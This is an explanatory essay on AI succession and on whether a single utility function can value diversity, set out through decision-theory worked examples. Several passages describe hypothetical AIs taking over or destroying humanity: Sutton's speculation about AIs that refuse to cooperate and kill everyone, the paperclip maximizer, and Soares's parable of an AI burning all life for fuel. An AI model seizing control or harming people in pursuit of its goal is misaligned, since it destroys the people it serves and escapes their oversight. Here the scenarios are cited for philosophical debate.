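# Preferences for diversity as a single utility function, and the objection to a single-goal AI successor

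## The objection to an AI successor with one goal

AI succession is the idea that artificial intelligence could one day replace humanity as the leading form of intelligent life, and that this might be a good thing. Some people accept the idea outright, while others accept it only on conditions. A common condition is that the successor be a civilization of many different minds with many different projects, rather than a machine devoted to a single goal. The usual example of such a machine is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that ranks every possible future by the number of paperclips in it and turns whatever it can reach into paperclips.

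A short reply to this condition comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. A single goal can be to have many different things, so having only one goal cannot in itself be the problem. This reply holds in many cases and fails in some, and its defenders can also broaden it until it is trivially true.

### Who would accept a successor

Sigal Samuel of Vox defines "AI successionists" as people who think that artificial intelligence "is our rightful heir". In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) quotes her definition and objects that the label hides a second group, who want humans to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Many in this group reject a future in which separately built machines displace us. The condition about single goals applies to the separately built machines, though the best-known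 defenders of succession tend not to distinguish clearly between these machines and humans who become posthuman.

Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk had a well-known argument about this at a birthday party. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities* quotes the New York Times account of it. The piece is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building superintelligent AI any time soon. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

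Musk told the story again in April 2026 while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and claimed that OpenAI exists because of that insult (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). In an earlier version, he said that Page hoped for something like a "digital god" (Fortune, 2023). The accounts also disagree on the year, which is 2015 in Musk's testimony and 2013 in Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Because so much of this comes from Musk, Page's position is best treated as reported rather than confirmed.

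Musk's own position has become unclear. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Musk had long used the phrase as a warning about humanity's role, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described the post as a recasting of that warning and said he was still concerned about safety. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reported that many readers took the post as an endorsement of AI replacing humanity. In December he said on a podcast that he wanted a future in which both humanity and AI develop, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026).

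Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and reward), gave a fuller argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025. He said that no government or organization gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable.

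All of this is a forecast, and Sutton grants that it allows both good and bad outcomes. He welcomes succession for separate reasons. He thinks that designed intelligence marks one of the great stages of the universe, after dust, stars, planets and life, and that people can choose to see AIs as offspring and take pride in them. In the remarks that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, he went further. He imagined AIs that refuse to cooperate, take over and kill everyone, and asked whether it is "so bad" that humans are not the final form of intelligent life. That is hard to reconcile with his statement to Patel that change should be voluntary.

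Neither Page nor Sutton defends a single-goal successor. Page's utopia, as the New York Times reported it, begins with many kinds of intelligence, although a contest that "the best" wins could leave only one. Sutton explicitly prefers "decentralized cooperation" to a common purpose, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* explains the phrase as people or machines pursuing different goals to mutual benefit. So the single-goal successor is mostly an accident that critics expect, and hardly anyone in this dispute proposes it as an ideal.

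Yudkowsky (2017), in *Cosmopolitan value*, concludes from this that the two sides disagree about facts. He uses "cosmopolitan" for someone who is ready to value the lives and aims of very different beings. He says that people who worry about AI are often cosmopolitans too, and would welcome a strange civilization of non-organic beings who appreciate their own daily lives, but "paperclip maximizers don't do that!" He thinks anyone who really understood what a paperclip maximizer would do with the universe would be as horrified as he is. He is probably right about much of the disagreement, but his argument is less convincing for Sutton's darkest case, where everyone agrees on the facts (the AIs have killed us all) and still has to decide how bad it is.

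### Two stories about the far future

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander starts from the quarrel between Page and Musk and says he could take either side, depending on which story he tells himself.

In the optimistic story, future AIs are a lot like humans, only smarter. They live in peace with humans for a while, and some humans and AIs merge into cyborgs. Then the AIs and cyborgs colonize the galaxy, while the remaining humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. The new civilization remembers its human ancestors fondly but goes its own way. It has art that humans could understand no better than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*, scientific and philosophical questions beyond human understanding, quarrels between political factions, and monuments to the great robots of the past.

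In the pessimistic story, a paperclip maximizer kills all humans and turns the rest of the galaxy into paperclips. It is not conscious. It may hand tasks to subroutines or run several centres to cope with light-speed delays, but these are also non-conscious paperclip maximizers. It makes no art, ignores philosophy, and does science only to improve its paperclip-making technology. It erases the records of human history because their atoms could be made into paperclips.

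Alexander expects something between the two, and would call the result fine or catastrophic depending on which features it took from each story. It matters to him that the successors are conscious, are clearly distinct individuals, care about art and philosophy, and do not replace humanity by force. Others emphasize only one of these features. The cosmologist Martin Rees, for example, emphasizes consciousness in Daniel Faggella's interview *Martin Rees - If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

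The paperclip maximizer is a problematic example because it fails every one of Alexander's tests at once. It is a murderer and has no inner life, and either fact would be enough to make most people reject it, whatever they thought about variety. To isolate the objection to its single goal, suppose that humanity had died out peacefully for unrelated reasons, and that the machine was conscious and enjoyed its work. Many people would still find a galaxy of paperclips a sad end to the story compared with the factions, monuments and incomprehensible novels, and the objection is an attempt to express that remaining sense of loss.

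Astral Codex Ten also begins to explain why a single goal would lead to such a barren place. Even a paperclip maximizer will want to study physics, because some activities serve almost any goal, but others do not. Alexander suspects that music is a by-product of other features of the human brain, and that art may owe a lot to people's drive to show off to one another. An AI ruthlessly optimized for a specific goal might have neither.

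### The objection and the formal reply

Set out as an argument, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Diversity is valuable: a future should contain many kinds of beings, lives and pursuits, and an acceptable successor must leave it some.
2. A successor with a single goal would produce no diversity.
3. So a successor with a single goal is not an acceptable successor.

The second half of premise 1 is necessary because something valuable can still be worth giving up for something better. People arrive at premise 2 by generalizing from the paperclip maximizer.

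A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for better options. The formal reply to the objection is that a utility function can assign higher numbers to more diverse worlds, so an agent with a single utility function will not necessarily make the world uniform.

If that is right, premise 2 is false as a general claim, although it is still true of paperclips. The reply doesn't dispute premise 1, so someone can make it and still value diversity as much as anyone. The reply is also only about what is possible, and gives no reason to expect that an AI people actually build will have a utility function of the friendly kind. Yudkowsky mentions the thesis that agents with random utility functions would achieve only a tiny fraction of the value available, even by very broad-minded standards.

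A parable by Soares in If Anyone Builds It contains a similar, informal reply. One engineer doubts that an AI would be "monomaniacal". Another answers that humans would look monomaniacal to a machine that wanted titanium cubes. Humans would turn galaxy after galaxy into happy civilizations and never use one for cubes. The lives in those galaxies would seem very different to the people living them, but about the same to the machine. Anything an agent pursues consistently can be described as "one thing" if the description is broad enough.

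### What a utility function is

The reply depends on technical terms whose everyday meanings are misleading, so a small example helps. Suppose Nadia is deciding whether to go for a hike, visit a museum or stay at home on Saturday.

Her *preference relation* is her ranking of these options by "at least as good as", which decision theorists write as ≽. She ranks the hike above the museum and the museum above staying at home. The relation is *complete* if it ranks every pair of options, allowing ties. It is *transitive* if A is at least as good as C whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C.

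Real people's preferences are not always complete or transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids in Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. It also describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. After three swaps she has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less, and the dealer can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many take it as a reason to think that rational preferences are transitive. The pump works only if she is always willing to pay some small sum for the next swap.

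If there are finitely many options and the ranking is complete and transitive, a utility function always exists. One simple way to construct it is to assign each option the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. Staying at home gets 1, the museum 2 and the hike 3. The numbers 0, 7 and 1,000 would work just as well, because only the order matters at this stage.

Choosing between gambles requires more than a ranking. Suppose rain would cancel the hike and leave Nadia at home, and the chance of sun is one half. The *expected utility* of planning the hike is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. With the numbers 1, 2 and 3, it is ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, the same as the museum's. With 0, 7 and 1,000, it is 500, far above the museum's 7. Both sets of numbers give the same ranking for Saturday, but only the second makes the hike the better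 plan when the weather is uncertain, so one needs a way to fix the distances between the numbers.

Frank Ramsey pioneered a method in the 1920s, refined by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, for working out the distances from Nadia's preferences between gambles. If staying at home is assigned 0 and the hike 10, we can find the museum's value by asking her what chance of sun would make planning the hike exactly as good to her as the museum. If she answers 60 per cent, the museum gets 6, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. She should then go to the museum if the chance of sun is 50 per cent, since planning the hike is worth only 5, but plan the hike if the chance is 70 per cent, which makes it worth 7. Numbers of this kind exist only if her preferences between gambles meet some conditions beyond completeness and transitivity.

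None of this required knowing what Nadia feels. Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, and explained preferences by saying that people preferred whatever gave them more of it. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure such a quantity and that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. In the modern theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, preference comes first and the utility function is derived from it. Nadia may never have heard of utility, and she goes to the hills for the view or the company, not to increase her utility.

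Unlike Nadia, an AI might actually compute a number for each option before acting, because its designers could write a utility function into its program. What it brought about would still depend on which states of the world scored highly. The paperclip maximizer fills the galaxy with paperclips because its function counts paperclips. Under the definitions, the options can be whole futures as well as Saturdays, and the numbers need not rise with the quantity of any one kind of object. A ranking of futures can therefore put Alexander's robot civilization far above any quantity of identical things.

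The people who object to a single-goal successor presumably understand the mathematics of preference. They may mean that its goal would be too simple, that it would always seek more resources, or that a single agent would control everything. An AI that maximized diversity might not give them what they want. Soares's parable ends with an AI that burns every living thing for fuel and fills the galaxies with puppet shows that nobody watches, in which no two of the puppets' lines are alike.

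## Building a utility function that rewards diversity

The formal reply rests on the mathematical claim that a single utility function can rank varied futures above uniform ones. The proof is shortest when only finitely many futures are possible, and it uses the counting method that gave Nadia's hike a 3.

### Finitely many futures

For any finite set of futures and any complete and transitive ranking ≽ of them, let u(x) be the number of futures that x is at least as good as, counting x itself. To prove that u reproduces the ranking, we need to show that u(x) ≥ u(y) when x ≽ y, and u(x) < u(y) otherwise.

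Suppose that x ≽ y. If y is at least as good as some future z, then by transitivity so is x. So x gets a point for every future that y gets a point for, and u(x) ≥ u(y).

Now suppose x is not at least as good as y. By completeness y ≽ x, so y scores a point for every future that earns x a point. It also scores a point for itself, which x does not get, so u(y) > u(x).

This argument applies whatever the futures contain. An agent might rank four galaxies from worst to best: one full of paperclips, one with a single civilization, one with ten civilizations, and Alexander's galaxy of factions, monuments and incomprehensible novels. Their utilities would be 1, 2, 3 and 4. A paperclip maximizer would rank the galaxy of paperclips highest, but its utility function would also number the galaxies from worst to best.

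Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, states that a ranking on a finite set has a utility function if and only if it is complete and transitive. Any ranking that comes from numbers has both properties because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and if a ≥ b and b ≥ c, then a ≥ c.

This proves that a utility function exists but doesn't give a practical way to construct one. It assigns numbers to an existing ranking, and nobody could write out a ranking of every possible future of a galaxy.

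### Infinitely many futures

Counting can fail to represent an agent's preferences when there are infinitely many futures. Suppose the agent prefers more wilderness, and future 1 leaves the whole galaxy wild, future 2 half of it, future 3 a third, and so on. Each future is at least as good as infinitely many others, so every count is infinite, even though the agent prefers each future to the next.

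Weights solve the problem if the set is *countable*, which means that we can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. The n-th future gets a weight of 1/2ⁿ, so the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. They add up to 1, so no total can be infinite. We define u(x) as the sum of the weights of all the futures that x is at least as good as. The proof works as before, because the extra point that y scored for itself is now y's own weight, which is more than zero. In the wilderness example, future 1 scores 1, future 2 scores ½ and future 3 scores ¼.

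Dean proves the countable case differently. He goes down the list of options and gives each new one a number that fits among those already assigned. He can always find such a number because there is another number between any two.

If an agent can divide matter in any proportion, the possible futures form a continuum, and no list includes them all. Completeness and transitivity are then not enough to guarantee a utility function. The economist Gérard Debreu found the missing condition, which *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) and Dean state in slightly different forms. In Dean's version, there must be a countable set of landmark options such that whenever x is better than y, some landmark lies between them or ties with one of them. Fractions are landmarks of this kind on the number line, since they can all be listed and there is one between any two numbers.

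Landmarks are hard to have intuitions about, so economists usually rely on a simpler condition, continuity. A ranking is continuous if, whenever x is better than y, everything close enough to x is also better than everything close enough to y. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) states Debreu's theorem for options that are amounts of several goods. A complete and transitive ranking of these options is continuous if and only if some continuous utility function represents it. Some preferences for diversity are not continuous, and a few have no utility function.

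In *Technical Results on Regular Preferences and Demand*, Border shows how to build the function when the agent also prefers more of every good to less. Each mix of goods is matched with an even mix (the same amount of each good) that the agent ranks as equally good. Very small even mixes are worse than the original and very large ones are better, and a continuous ranking has no jumps, so one in between must tie. The utility of the original mix is the amount of each good in the matching even mix.

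### Gambles between futures

An agent that has to act rarely knows which future will result, so it also needs preferences between gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between gambles follow expected utility if they meet four conditions, usually called axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, now applied to gambles. The other two are new:

- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Nadia's answer of 60 per cent identified such a gamble.
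- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a 30 per cent chance of A, and otherwise C, is better than a 30 per cent chance of B, and otherwise C. The same goes for any other chance above zero and for any C.

If the axioms hold, we can assign numbers, called utilities, to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary.

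The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't specify what the outcomes are or what the agent likes about them, so an agent can satisfy them with or without a taste for variety. Economists model a taste for variety with convexity and diminishing marginal utility, and *axioms for expected utility theory* lists both among the extra assumptions that people often add for practical purposes.

### Twelve units of matter

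Suppose an agent has 12 units of matter to divide among three kinds of civilization, A, B and C. The division (10,1,1) gives A ten units and the others one each. There are 91 possible divisions in whole units.

If the agent's utility is the sum of the three amounts, all 91 divisions score 12, so the agent cares how much civilization there is but not which kind. Now let its utility be the sum of the square roots of the amounts, √a + √b + √c. The last column of the table triples the weight on A, making the utility 3√a + √b + √c.

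| Division | Sum | Sum of square roots | With weights 3, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12,0,0) | 12 | 3.46 | 10.39 |
| (6,6,0) | 12 | 4.90 | 9.80 |
| (10,1,1) | 12 | 5.16 | 11.49 |
| (4,4,4) | 12 | 6.00 | 10.00 |

With square roots, the even division scores highest and the uniform one lowest. Border's construction shows roughly how strong this preference is. The uniform galaxy is exactly as good as an even mix with 1⅓ units of each kind, because 3 × √(1⅓) is also 3.46. That mix uses only 4 units of matter, so the agent would give up as much as two thirds of its matter to have three kinds of civilization instead of one.

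The preference comes from *diminishing returns*, meaning that each additional unit of a kind adds less than the one before. The first unit of A adds 1 to the total, the second adds 0.41 and the twelfth only 0.15. If the agent moves the twelfth unit from A to an empty B, it loses 0.15 and gains 1. It can keep raising the total this way until each kind has four units.

The weighted agent values A most and would choose a galaxy of only A over an even split, but it prefers a mostly-A mixture to either. At the best division, a small amount of extra matter adds the same value whichever kind it goes to. For a kind with weight w and existing amount a, that added value is proportional to w/√a. Setting these values equal makes √a proportional to w, so the amounts are in the ratio of the squared weights, 9:1:1. That gives about 9.8 units to A and 1.1 to each of the others, and the best division in whole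 units is (10,1,1).

The minorities survive here partly because the formula uses a square root, which is so steep near zero that a small enough amount of a new kind always adds more utility than the same amount added to the favourite, however large the favourite's weight. If matter comes only in whole units, a weight of 7 on A is enough to eliminate B and C, because the twelfth unit of A adds 7 × 0.147, or about 1.03, while the first unit of B adds only 1. Diminishing returns therefore favour mixtures but do not guarantee that every kind is included.

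Returns can also increase. If the agent adds up the squares of the amounts, (12,0,0) scores 144 and (4,4,4) scores 48. The value of another unit still depends on what already exists, but now the agent prefers to add to whatever is already most abundant.

A guaranteed mixture has higher utility than a gamble between uniform galaxies. If a coin toss decides between a galaxy full of A and a galaxy full of B, the expected utility is 3.46, the same as for either galaxy alone. Splitting the matter between A and B for certain has a utility of 4.90. The coin toss adds variety to the possible outcomes, but each outcome contains only one kind of civilization.

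### When every item has a fixed value

A paperclip maximizer has no diminishing returns. Each paperclip adds the same amount to its utility whether it is the first or the trillionth.

The textbook chapter *Separability* discusses goals of this type in general. Preferences are *weakly separable* if the ranking of two options that differ in one part never depends on the other parts. They are *strongly separable* if this also holds for options that differ in several parts. In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959), Debreu showed that, under some technical conditions and with at least three parts that matter, strongly separable preferences are exactly those with an *additive* utility function, which gives each part its own value and adds up the values.

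We can treat the 12 units of matter as 12 slots, each holding A, B or C. If an agent's preferences are weakly separable over the slots, the slots are all alike, and A is the best thing to put in one of them, then A is the best thing to put in any of them, whatever the others hold. Replacing the Bs and Cs in any mixed division with As, one at a time, is an improvement at every step, so the best galaxy contains only A.

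When items use different amounts of matter, the agent compares them by value per unit of matter. If a cathedral is always worth 10 and takes 5 units, and a garden is always worth 3 and takes 1, the agent prefers any cathedral to any garden. But it will use all its matter for gardens, because they yield 3 per unit and cathedrals yield 2. Even if it valued a thousand other goods, each at a fixed value, it would still make only gardens unless one of those goods yielded more than 3 per unit.

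The agent with utility √a + √b + √c avoids this because its preferences are not separable over the slots. If eleven slots hold A, it prefers B in the twelfth, and if eleven hold B, it prefers A there. But separability depends on how the outcome is divided into parts, and this agent's preferences are separable over the three kinds because its utility is a sum with one term for each kind.

Everyday preferences are often not separable over items. *Separability* gives the example of someone who enjoys a glass of wine now and then but would not want one every day. It also raises the question of why it might be a mistake for a student to rank the available courses individually and sign up for the top four. One reason is that the top four might all teach the same thing.

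The argument for uniformity has two exceptions. If A and B are equally good, the agent will accept a mixture but has no reason to seek one. If the slots differ, for example because A does best near hot stars and B near cool ones, an agent with fixed values could produce a mixture without caring about variety. But when one item is best per unit of resource, fixed values lead to a uniform galaxy. Having a single utility function does not by itself lead to uniformity, since the sum of square roots is also a single utility function.

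### The same idea in economics

Economists have worked with functions like this for decades. In *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (1977), Dixit and Stiglitz asked whether markets produce too many different products or too few. They noted that economists had found the desirability of variety hard to model, but that an ordinary utility function over the quantities of all possible products already captures it. With such a function, a consumer who is indifferent between a unit of one good and a unit of another will prefer half a unit of each.

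Their main example raises each amount to a power ρ between 0 and 1, adds the results, and raises the total to the power 1/ρ. If ρ is ½, this is the square of the sum of square roots, so it ranks the divisions of matter in the same order as before. If ρ is 1, it is the plain sum, and in their words "diversity is not valued at all".

Squaring does change how an agent ranks gambles. Suppose an agent can have (10,1,1) for certain, or a 65 per cent chance of (4,4,4) and otherwise (12,0,0). The certain option has the higher expected utility under the sum of square roots (5.16 against 5.11), but the gamble has the higher expected utility under the squared version (27.6 against 26.6). Two agents can therefore agree about which galaxies are better and still disagree about which risks to take to get them.

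Dixit and Stiglitz also considered start-up costs, which leave fewer resources to share as variety increases. Suppose founding each civilization uses up 3 of the 12 units. Under the sum of square roots, a single civilization gets the remaining 9 units and scores 3. Two civilizations share 6 units and score 3.46, while three share 3 units and score 3 again. The agent founds two, because the added diversity of a third wouldn't make up for the units used to found it.

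The property behind all this is called *convexity*. In *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice*, De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2016) define a preference for diversification as follows: if several options are equally good, any blend of them is at least as good as each one. They show that this is equivalent to convexity for continuous preferences where more is better. Even the plain sum meets this weak requirement, because it gives every division of the same total an equal score. An agent that rewards mixtures needs *strict* convexity, which makes a blend of two different but equally good options better than either.

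Convexity also explains why the even division won. In *Naive Diversification Preferences and their Representation*, De Giorgi and Mahmoud show that the investors who prefer equal splits are those who have convex preferences and treat the alternatives as interchangeable. An agent that treats the three kinds of civilization as interchangeable is indifferent between (10,1,1), (1,10,1) and (1,1,10). Their average is (4,4,4), which by convexity is at least as good as any of them. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the kinds are no longer interchangeable, and the best division is no longer even.

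Investors usually diversify to reduce risk, whereas the agent with the square-root utility function wants three kinds of civilization even when it knows exactly what will happen. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli advised people to divide goods that are in danger into several portions instead of risking them all together. A merchant who follows this advice will split a cargo between two ships, but would be willing to load everything onto one if he knew it would arrive.

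## Preferences for diversity that have no utility function

The preference for diversity in the square-root example amounts to a single utility function, but not every preference for diversity does. Exceptions include an agent that puts diversity ahead of everything else and an agent that cannot rank two very different cultures.

### When diversity always comes first

Suppose an agent cares about the number of kinds of civilization in the galaxy, k, and their total population in billions, x. It always prefers more kinds to fewer, and considers population only to break ties. Economists call such preferences *lexicographic* because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters match. Philosophers speak of one value *trumping* another. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) gives the example of using one's limbs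 and eating chocolate, where no amount of chocolate could outweigh the use of even a little finger.

The function u = k + x/(1+x), where k is the number of kinds and x is the population in billions, gives each galaxy a single number that ranks it first by kinds and then by population. The fraction x/(1+x) rises with the population but never reaches 1, so a larger population can never make up for having one fewer kind. Three kinds with 1 billion people score 3.5, and three kinds with 99 billion score 3.99. Four kinds with only 10 million people between them score 4.01.

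Now suppose that diversity is a continuous score d, which can take any value between 0 and 1, perhaps because it measures how evenly the kinds share the available matter. There are no longer any gaps between scores for the population to fit into. Debreu showed in 1954 that a lexicographic ranking of this sort has no utility function at all. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, outlines the proof, which in terms of galaxies goes as follows:

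1. Suppose a utility function u exists. At any score d, the agent prefers 2 billion people to 1 billion, so u(d,2) is greater than u(d,1), and there is an interval between the two numbers.
2. If e is a higher score than d, the agent prefers (e,1) to (d,2). So the interval for e lies above the interval for d, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction, so each score has a fraction of its own.
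4. We can number all the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, which would let us number all the scores too. But the scores form a continuum, and no list includes them all. So u does not exist.

The ranking is complete and transitive, but it has no countable set of landmarks. Any landmark between (d,2) and (d,1) must have the score d, so the ranking would need a separate landmark for every score.

Experts sometimes misjudge when a utility function exists. *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* criticizes the finance scholars Fama and Miller for asserting that completeness and transitivity are always enough to guarantee one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences makes the opposite mistake by citing Debreu's example as evidence that a utility function can fail to exist even for a finite set of options, which the counting proof rules out.

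The exception may not matter much in practice. Any real agent measures diversity to a limited number of decimal places. If it rounds d to the nearest thousandth, there are only 1,001 possible scores, so we can number them in order and use the earlier formula again. Even without rounding, the agent could store two numbers for each galaxy and compare the second only when the first ones tie, so it would always know which galaxy it preferred. Expressing the goal as two numbers in a fixed order would not reassure anyone who fears a single-goal successor.

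### Tiny risks to diversity

Gambles cause trouble even when diversity is a whole number. Take three galaxies:

- **A:** three kinds of civilization and 99 billion people
- **B:** three kinds and 1 billion people
- **C:** two kinds and 99 billion people

The agent prefers A to B and B to C. It can choose either B for certain or a gamble that yields A but carries some risk of C. If diversity always comes first, the agent chooses B even when the risk is one in a trillion, because B guarantees three kinds. If the risk is zero, the gamble is the same as A, which the agent prefers to B. No level of risk makes the gamble exactly as good as B, so these preferences violate the continuity axiom, which requires such a level to exist.

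An agent that maximized the expected value of k + x/(1+x) would instead take the gamble at any risk below 49 per cent, because A scores 3.99, B scores 3.5 and C scores 2.99. It would accept a nearly even chance of losing a whole kind of civilization for the sake of a larger population. The formula ranks the galaxies correctly but gets the agent's attitude to risk badly wrong.

Giving diversity more weight lowers the risk the agent will accept. With u = 1,000k + x/(1+x), it accepts risks below about one in 2,000. In general, it accepts any risk below (u(A) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(C)). This threshold is above zero for every utility function that ranks the three galaxies correctly, so no such function can make the agent refuse every risk.

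Refusing every risk would be a strange policy, though. Almost anything an agent does slightly changes the chance of losing a civilization, so the agent would have to base every decision on those slight changes, and its concern for population would hardly ever affect what it did. Most people who say that diversity comes first probably mean that it carries a very large weight, and an agent that gives it such a weight can satisfy all the axioms. Others may mean that diversity comes first only up to a certain threshold. Chang reports that some philosophers accept such thresholds while denying that any value trumps another outright. A strict threshold still breaks the continuity axiom, because the agent will refuse every tiny risk of falling below it.

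### Two cultures that cannot be ranked

The lexicographic agent has a definite preference between any two different galaxies. Someone who values diversity may lack a definite preference between some galaxies, especially if they believe there are several basic values with no common unit.

Suppose a galaxy has room for one more culture, which could be devoted to music (M) or to mathematics (N). The agent does not think either is better. To test whether it considers them equally good, we can improve M slightly, say by adding one more good composer, and call the result M+. If the agent considered M and N equally good, any improvement to M would make it prefer M+ to N. If it still has no preference, it did not consider M and N equally good.

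Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Joseph Raz gave a well-known version in which someone must choose between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Duncan Luce published an older version, about preferences, in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

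To see why one number per option cannot express the agent's view, consider what the numbers for M and N could be:

- If u(M) is greater than u(N), the function ranks music above mathematics, and the agent does not.
- If u(M) is less than u(N), the function ranks mathematics above music, and the agent does not do that either.
- If the two are equal, then u(M+), which is greater than u(M), is also greater than u(N). The function ranks M+ above N, and again the agent does not.

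Any two numbers are either equal or one is greater than the other, so no utility function represents these preferences. They can be transitive, but they are not complete.

*The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) reaches a different conclusion from Raz's. Chang thinks M and N could still be comparable, through a fourth relation she calls *on a par*. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang finds it implausible that one small step back up the series could make the comparison impossible. She concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Critics dispute the argument, but even if she is right, a single utility function fails because it cannot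 express a fourth relation.

### Several utility functions at once

Von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted that a person might not always be able to decide between two options. They suggested that a theory without completeness would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not develop the idea.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed such a theory. It still uses a single function. If the agent prefers one gamble to another, the preferred gamble has the higher expected utility, and if it finds them equally good, their expected utilities are equal. But a gamble can have higher expected utility without being preferred, because the function also ranks gambles that the agent doesn't rank. Aumann published corrections in 1964 and 2019.

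Using a set of utility functions instead of a single one removes the extra preferences. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004), one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as much expected utility. Suppose the agent has two functions, one favouring music and the other mathematics, and let N+ be a slightly improved mathematical culture.

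| Culture | Function favouring music | Function favouring mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| M+ | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| N | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| N+ | 5 | 9 | 7 |

Both functions rank M+ above M, so the agent does too. They rank M and N in opposite orders, and do the same with M+ and N, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. Their average, which is a function of Aumann's kind, ranks M+ above N, and the average alone doesn't show that the agent has no such preference.

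The two functions can agree about which of two gambles is better even when they disagree about which gives the better result on each outcome. Suppose a coin toss decides what the agent gets. One gamble gives M+ on heads and N+ on tails, and the other gives N on heads and M on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent cannot rank the two results. But both functions give the first gamble an expected utility of 7 and the second 6, so the agent prefers the first. The philosopher Caspar Hare, who introduced this puzzle, saw reasons for and against this preference. The first gamble is sure to deliver an improved culture, but it is hard to say why it is better when neither of its possible results is better than what the other gamble would have given.

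Dubra and colleagues showed that a suitable set of functions exists if the agent's preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. The set of possible outcomes must also be compact, as any finite set is. In a 2002 draft of the paper, under the name Manolo Sr., *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, the continuity condition is that if each gamble in a series is at least as good as its counterpart in another series, the same must hold for the gambles that the two series approach. An agent that always puts diversity first breaks this condition as well. It prefers galaxy B to a gamble with a one in ten risk of C, to one with a one in a hundred risk, and so on, but these gambles approach A, which it prefers to B. So a set of utility functions cannot represent that agent either.

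When the functions disagree, the theory does not determine what the agent should choose. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the agent may choose any option that is not worse than any other available option. If M, M+ and N are available, it may choose M+ or N, but not M. Raz thought reason supports either choice. Other philosophers think the agent can only "plump" for one without a reason. An agent that plumped at random each time it settled a new planet would fill the galaxy with both cultures, even though neither of its functions assigned extra value to variety.

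### Ignorance, vagueness and forced choices

Some philosophers deny that options can be incomparable. They think that one of the two cultures is better, or that they are exactly equal, and that we don't know which. On this view a complete ranking exists and can have an ordinary utility function, though perhaps nobody can write it down.

John Broome argues instead that incomparability is really vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle whether they are. "Better than" might be vague in the same way. Broome's main argument depends on a rule about comparative words, and critics have offered many counterexamples to it. Gustafsson (2013) added a new one, but he also thinks the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate. So even if Broome's rule is wrong, his view of the examples could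 be right.

Vagueness would do little to defend the claim about a single utility function. Each way of making "better" precise would give a complete ranking, which a utility function might represent, but nothing would make any one of these functions correct. We would again have a set of functions that agree on some comparisons and disagree on others.

These are also disputes about value, whereas a utility function represents preferences. An agent can lack a preference between two cultures even if one is better, and a programmer can give an AI a complete ranking even if the cultures are incomparable. The small-improvement argument therefore doesn't rule out an AI that has one utility function and values diversity. It shows only that such an AI could not share the view of someone who finds M and N impossible to rank.

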